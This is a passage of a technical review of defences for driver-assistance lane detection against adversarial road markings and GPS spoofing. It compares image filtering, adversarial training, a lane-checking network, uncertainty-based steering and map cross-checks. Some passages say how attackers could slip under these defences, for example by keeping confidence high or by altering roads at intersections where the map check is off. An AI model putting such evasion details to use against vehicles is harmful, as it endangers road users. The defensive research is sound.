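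The United States does not apply these UN regulations. Its regulator, NHTSA, can investigate a system after crashes. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that NHTSA began investigating OpenPilot in September 2026, after five collisions with stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11. No one had tampered with the road in the reported crashes, but if OpenPilot was driving, the people supervising it still did not prevent them.

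## Defences and how they were tested

Carmakers and regulators rely on the driver to correct a wrong steering command, but an attack can push a car out of its lane in about a second, so researchers have looked for defences that work without the driver. The car's software can filter the camera image, use a lane detector trained on attacked images, check each predicted boundary, compare the boundaries with a map or another sensor, or steer more cautiously when the boundaries are uncertain.

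A good test includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and tries to get past it. A defence that hasn't been tested this way may look strong but fail once attackers learn of it. Backdoors need other remedies, but pruning or fine-tuning the model left most of the backdoors' effect intact.

### Filtering the camera image

In 2021, Sato and colleagues tried five filters on the images that OpenPilot's lane detector receives, none of which requires retraining the detector. They tried JPEG compression, which discards fine detail; bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels; and median blurring, which Han and colleagues also tried on poisoned images. Sato's team also added random noise and passed images through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it.

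Filters work best on very small changes. If bit-depth reduction leaves 8 brightness levels out of 256, each level covers 32 values. Brightening a pixel by 4 then changes its level only one time in eight, whereas brightening it by 60 always does. Sato and colleagues suspect that the filters failed because they suit changes too slight for people to see, while an altered road surface is visible but looks harmless.

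A filter strong enough to remove visible marks can also remove lane paint. Far from the car, a lane line may be only two pixels wide. In a five-by-five median filter, the line fills at most 10 of the 25 pixels, so the median is an asphalt value and the line disappears.

On recorded drives, every filter lowered the attack's success rate at some setting, but at those settings the car also left its lane more often when it was not under attack. At settings that did not worsen normal driving, 99% to 100% of the attacks still succeeded, so an attacker would not need to adapt the attack to the filters.

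Chen and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 2025 with a later OpenPilot network, though they tested its estimate of the distance to the car ahead rather than its lane detection. The table gives the average error in metres under the repeated gradient attack, except in the last column, which gives the error under random noise. "Randomization" means randomly resizing the image, padding its edges or adding noise.

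| Distance to the car ahead | Attack, no filter | Attack, median blurring | Attack, randomization | Random noise, randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 m | 34.45 | 25.57 | 5.04 | 4.51 |
| 20–40 m | 8.43 | 6.65 | −0.20 | −0.21 |
| 40–60 m | 8.11 | 1.37 | −11.56 | −11.44 |
| 60–80 m | 8.49 | 2.20 | −21.25 | −24.18 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so randomization seems to cancel the attack but add an error of its own. Without the filter, random noise caused an error of no more than 0.30 metres. Randomization probably adds error because resizing an image makes the car ahead look nearer or farther away. A lane detector would have a similar problem, since padding one side of the image by 20 pixels shifts every lane boundary by 20 pixels unless the software reverses the shift afterwards.

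Median blurring worked better on stop signs than on lanes, raising average precision for stop signs under the one-step attack from 72.7% to 85.5%. A stop sign is still recognisable when blurred, but a lane detector also has to report the line's exact position.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. In the form that Chen and colleagues give, it looks for weights θ that solve

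min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part searches for the change δ, no larger than ε, that most increases the loss on image x with annotation y. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image. Repeating the search throughout training takes a lot of computation, and the finished network may be less accurate on ordinary images. The network also learns to resist only the kind of change that the search covers, so a detector trained on slight changes to every pixel may still fail when a few pixels change a lot.

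Researchers at Graz University of Technology tested this method in the driving simulator MetaDrive, using a system they had built in 2024 to study attacks. In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic connected RESA, SCNN and two general segmentation networks, ResNet-50 and ERFNet, to a simple steering controller. They ran 100 scenarios with the attack inserted into the camera stream and 100 with it drawn into the simulated road, and counted only scenarios that the car completed when there was no attack.

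An attack counted as successful if the car left the road, or if the network found fewer than two lane boundaries in more than half of the last 20 simulation steps. The car braked when the network found no lanes, so in some successful attacks it may have stopped rather than swerved.

*Securing the Lane* (2025) then tried Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and adversarial training on the same four networks. According to its abstract, noise and adversarial training significantly reduced attack success without lowering accuracy, while blur was disappointing. The abstract gives no figures and doesn't mention adaptive attacks.

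The result for noise seems to contradict Sato and colleagues, who found no filter that helped without harming normal driving, but the networks and attacks were different. A network can also keep its accuracy on still images while the car drives worse. An attacker can prepare for noise by looking for a change that works on average over many noisy copies of the image. The MetaDrive result is promising but preliminary until someone tests the defence against such an attack.

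Two related results from 2026 leave open whether training can protect a lane detector against attack. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, training on hard examples improved lane detectors by 4.23% under natural illusions such as shadows, not under attack. Dinashi's simulated car drove more safely under attack after adversarial training, but that training was applied to the steering network, not the lane detector.

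### An independent check of each lane

*Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Ju and Wagner, 2021) leaves the lane detector unchanged and adds a second network that classifies each predicted boundary as real or fake. Classifying boundaries is easier than finding them, so the second network needs only three layers.

The software first straightens the predicted boundary. At each point along the curve, it cuts out a short row of pixels at right angles to the curve and stacks these rows into an upright image of 128 × 40 pixels. In this image, a real boundary appears as a straight stripe down the middle, whatever its bend or perspective, while a false one shows bare asphalt or a stripe that drifts to one side. To train the second network, Xu and colleagues took real boundaries from the TuSimple annotations and made fake ones by drawing curves that start on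 a real boundary and then veer away. They also used adversarial training on this network.

Xu and colleagues tested the check with LaneNet on TuSimple's test images, using white-box attacks. One attack changed every pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range. The others changed only a limited area, but could change its pixels by any amount. This area either stayed the same size in the image, like something stuck to the lens, or shrank with distance, like something on the road. A fixed attack targets only LaneNet, while an adaptive one first misleads LaneNet and then alters the pixels along the false lane until the second network accepts it. The table gives the results.

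| Attack | Fake lanes detected, fixed attack | Fake lanes detected, adaptive attack | Real lanes rejected, fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight change to every pixel | 96.1% | 90.2% | 4.0% / 4.3% |
| Limited area, as on the lens | 99.5% | 99.5% | 3.9% / 4.2% |
| Limited area, as on the road | 98.3% | 97.7% | 5.3% / 4.5% |

Rejecting about 5% of real lanes is a considerable drawback. If errors on the two boundaries of the ego lane were independent, the check would reject at least one of them in nearly 10% of frames, or about twice a second at 20 frames a second. Software could wait for several rejections in a row before responding, but that would also delay its response to an attack.

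Setting the check to raise fewer false alarms makes it miss more attacks. When Xu and colleagues set it to reject only 1% of real lanes, it missed 16.0% of the fake lanes from the fixed attack on every pixel and 49.6% of those from the adaptive version. It missed 7% to 10% of those from the adaptive attacks on a limited area.

The adaptive attack was also weaker than it could have been. Its two stages ran separately, so the second could undo part of the first. Repeating the stages up to four times weakened the attack, raising the detection rate from 90.2% to 95.6%. Xu and colleagues leave to future work an attack that optimizes both goals together. The 90.2% is therefore an optimistic estimate of how often the check would catch a skilled attacker.

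The attacks on a limited area were meant to redraw every lane in the scene, but they changed LaneNet's output only near that area. The average overlap between the detected lanes and the attacker's target was 0.21 for the lens-like attack and 0.08 for the road-like one, compared with 0.72 for the attack on every pixel. Xu and colleagues conclude that LaneNet relies strongly on local features. A local change can still bend a boundary enough to misdirect a car, and the effect may spread further in detectors with message passing, such as SCNN.

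This local effect makes the high detection rates for these attacks less convincing. To keep the test stable, Xu and colleagues gave the second network the curve the attacker wanted instead of the one LaneNet produced. Most of that curve ran over unaltered road, where it was presumably easy to recognize as fake. A curve that followed the real lane marking and left it only near the altered area might be harder to reject.

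Such a check can't restore a boundary that an attack has erased, and it would probably accept a false line that looks like paint or a real line that belongs to another lane.

The check takes about 3 milliseconds per image, lowering the speed from 29.8 to 27 frames a second. Xu and colleagues say it should work with any lane detector, but they tested it only with LaneNet, on still images. They do not specify what the car should do when the check rejects a lane.

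### Steering by uncertain lanes

*End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence based on OpenPilot's confidence in its lane predictions, which dropped sharply as the car approached an altered stretch of road. When confidence is low, the original system relies less on the two lane boundaries and more on the predicted driving path, but the attack bends that path too. The proposed method plans and steers differently when confidence is low.

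It first estimates how far off each boundary point might be. The network already outputs one uncertainty value per point, which reflects noise in the data. To find out how unsure the model itself is, the software runs a network 20 times on the same frame, each time switching off a random selection of its units, and measures how much the results vary. The two variances add up:

σ²_total = σ²_data + σ²_model.

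If the standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.4 metres, they combine to 0.5 metres. The software moves the boundary point inwards by that amount, so a left boundary predicted at 1.8 metres from the car's line of travel moves to 1.3 metres. Uncertainty grows with distance, so the two corrected boundaries converge into a narrow triangle ahead of the car.

A cautious path runs between the corrected boundaries, closer to the more certain one. The software blends it with OpenPilot's usual path according to the confidence c:

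path = (1 − c) × cautious path + c × usual path.

If c is 0.3 and, at some distance ahead, the usual path lies 1 metre to the left and the cautious path 0.2 metres to the left, the blended path lies 0.44 metres to the left. The controller also penalizes steering close to the corrected boundaries, and the car brakes as hard as the system allows while confidence is low.

The method also stores the predictions from the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, and uses the most confident of them when confidence drops. This should help against a brief disturbance, but after 0.35 seconds of continuous attack, every stored prediction comes from an attacked frame.

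Jiao and colleagues tested the method against the attack by Sato and colleagues. On a recorded highway drive at 20 m/s, the original OpenPilot strayed more than 1.5 metres, and the method reduced the deviation by about 66.8%, to roughly half a metre. In the LGSVL simulator, the largest deviation fell from 0.8–1.2 metres to 0.1–0.4 metres. The reductions ranged from 55% to 91%, depending on the attack's settings, and the car stayed in its lane.

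Part of the gain in LGSVL may come from braking, because with the same steering over the same time, a car at 16 m/s moves about a third less sideways than one at 20 m/s. The recorded drive didn't allow speed changes, so the reduction there came from planning and steering alone.

In normal driving on the recorded highway, the car stayed centred with and without the new method. A test on one straight highway is not enough to show how often worn paint or a shadow would make the car brake hard for no reason, which is also dangerous in traffic.

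The attacker in these tests did not adapt to the defence. Confidence is an output of the network, so an attacker with white-box access could try to bend the detected lanes while keeping confidence high. Sato and Chen's attacks on other detectors already include confidence in the objective. If such an attack worked on OpenPilot, the new method would never switch on. Current versions of OpenPilot would also need a different defence design, since they no longer steer by detected lane boundaries.

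### Comparing detected lanes with a map

A map drawn in advance doesn't change when someone alters the road. In 2021, Sato and colleagues considered a map more practical for driver assistance than lidar, which then cost at least $4,000 per car. However, they warned that a map could cause false alarms, because a car never knows its exact position on it.

Self-driving taxis find their position on a detailed map using GPS, lidar and motion sensors, and false GPS signals can make them drift out of their lane. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how well LD³, a system that protects the car's positioning rather than its lane detector, works by checking that position against the lane detector's output.

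LD³ calculates the car's sideways distance from the lane centre twice, once from the map position (D_map) and once from the detected lane (D_lane). It then adds up the disagreement:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + |D_map − D_lane| − b).

The defence raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. With b = 0.6 metres and τ = 0.1 metres, a steady disagreement of 0.5 metres never triggers the alarm because it is below b. A steady disagreement of 0.66 metres exceeds b by 0.06 metres, so S rises to 0.06 on the first frame and 0.12 on the second, which triggers the alarm.

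LD³ detected all 562 GPS attacks that the researchers simulated on recorded drives and raised no false alarms. The researchers chose its settings using the same drives, which makes a perfect score easier to reach, but a separate 25-kilometre drive at night gave the same result.

The researchers also calculated that a fully informed attacker could push the car up to 0.7 metres off course without setting off the alarm, or 0.99 to 1.29 metres by waiting for moments when the lane detector happened to be wrong. A map check on lane centering would probably leave the attacker a similar margin. A shift of 0.7 metres takes a car almost to the edge of its lane on a highway, and on a local road 2.7 metres wide, the car would cross the line well before the alarm went off.

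The check against the map would also have to compare the shape of the lane further ahead. If an attack bends only the distant part of a boundary, the detected lane can match the map at the car's current position but still lead the car the wrong way.

### Which source to trust

An alarm triggered by a disagreement between two sources does not show which one is wrong. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2023) also compares sideways distances from lane detection and map matching, to detect false GPS signals. An attack on lane detection would produce the same disagreement, and a system that always treated GPS as the faulty source would then rely on the manipulated lane.

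LD³ avoids this by stopping the car in its lane and giving less weight to whichever source shows the larger deviation from the lane centre. If the recent deviations add up to 4 metres for one source and 1 metre for the other, LD³ divides each total by their geometric mean, √(4 × 1) = 2. This gives uncertainties of 2 and 0.5, so the second source has more influence on the steering. Shen and colleagues report that the car also stopped safely when they attacked the lane detector instead of GPS. They did not consider an attack on both at once.

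At 27 m/s and a deceleration of 4 m/s², the car needs about 7 seconds and more than 90 metres to stop. In four simulated highway attacks, the car crossed the lane line while braking but came to rest inside the lane.

Shen and colleagues also ran LD³ on a car-sized driverless test chassis in a car park at 2 and 4 m/s. With LD³, the chassis strayed 0.27 and 0.36 metres on average. Without LD³, it strayed more than 2 metres before the researchers stopped it by remote control. The lane detector returned only pixel coordinates, so the researchers replaced it with the true lane position from the map. The trial therefore tested the alarm and the stopping manoeuvre, not lane detection. It still went further than the published tests of image filters, lane checks and uncertainty-based steering, which used only recorded images or simulators.

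### Old maps, moved markings and other sensors

The comparison assumes an up-to-date map. Shen and colleagues note that an outdated lidar map can make the car's estimated position much less accurate, but they did not test this.

Under their formula, if road workers moved the markings by 0.8 metres, the first frame would raise S to 0.2 and the car would stop, although nobody had attacked it. A move of 0.4 metres would not trigger the alarm, but an attacker's steady shift of the detected lane could then reach 1 metre in one direction without an alarm, and only 0.2 metres in the other.

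Comparing the detector's output with a map can miss errors caused by old markings that are still faintly visible. If the detector follows these markings and the map still contains them, both show the same wrong lane and the comparison raises no alarm.

LD³ also switches off where the map shows no lane markings, for example at intersections. This hardly matters for GPS attacks, because the attacker can't choose where they take effect, and only 15 of 1,813 attack attempts reached their goal in such places. However, someone who alters the road can pick a place where LD³ is off. The false lane that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane in the 2021 study was at an intersection.

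Lidar can detect lane lines because paint and asphalt reflect its laser differently. It supplies its own light, so shadows and projected lanes should affect it much less than they affect a camera. A false line in reflective paint would probably still mislead both sensors.

The car's own motion is a weaker reference. Shen and colleagues tested a method from small robots that predicts the car's position from its steering commands and compares it with the measured position, but it did little better than guessing. On one drive with many bends, the prediction was off by an average of 1.08 metres within a second, more than the 0.735 metres that count as a successful attack on a highway. The error over a single frame is much smaller, so the check might catch a boundary that suddenly jumps, but not one that moves a little in every frame.

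A map that the car builds from its own cameras as it drives cannot replace one made in advance. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* showed in 2025 that attackers can also mislead maps built this way. An altered road would appear in the images used for both the map and lane detection.
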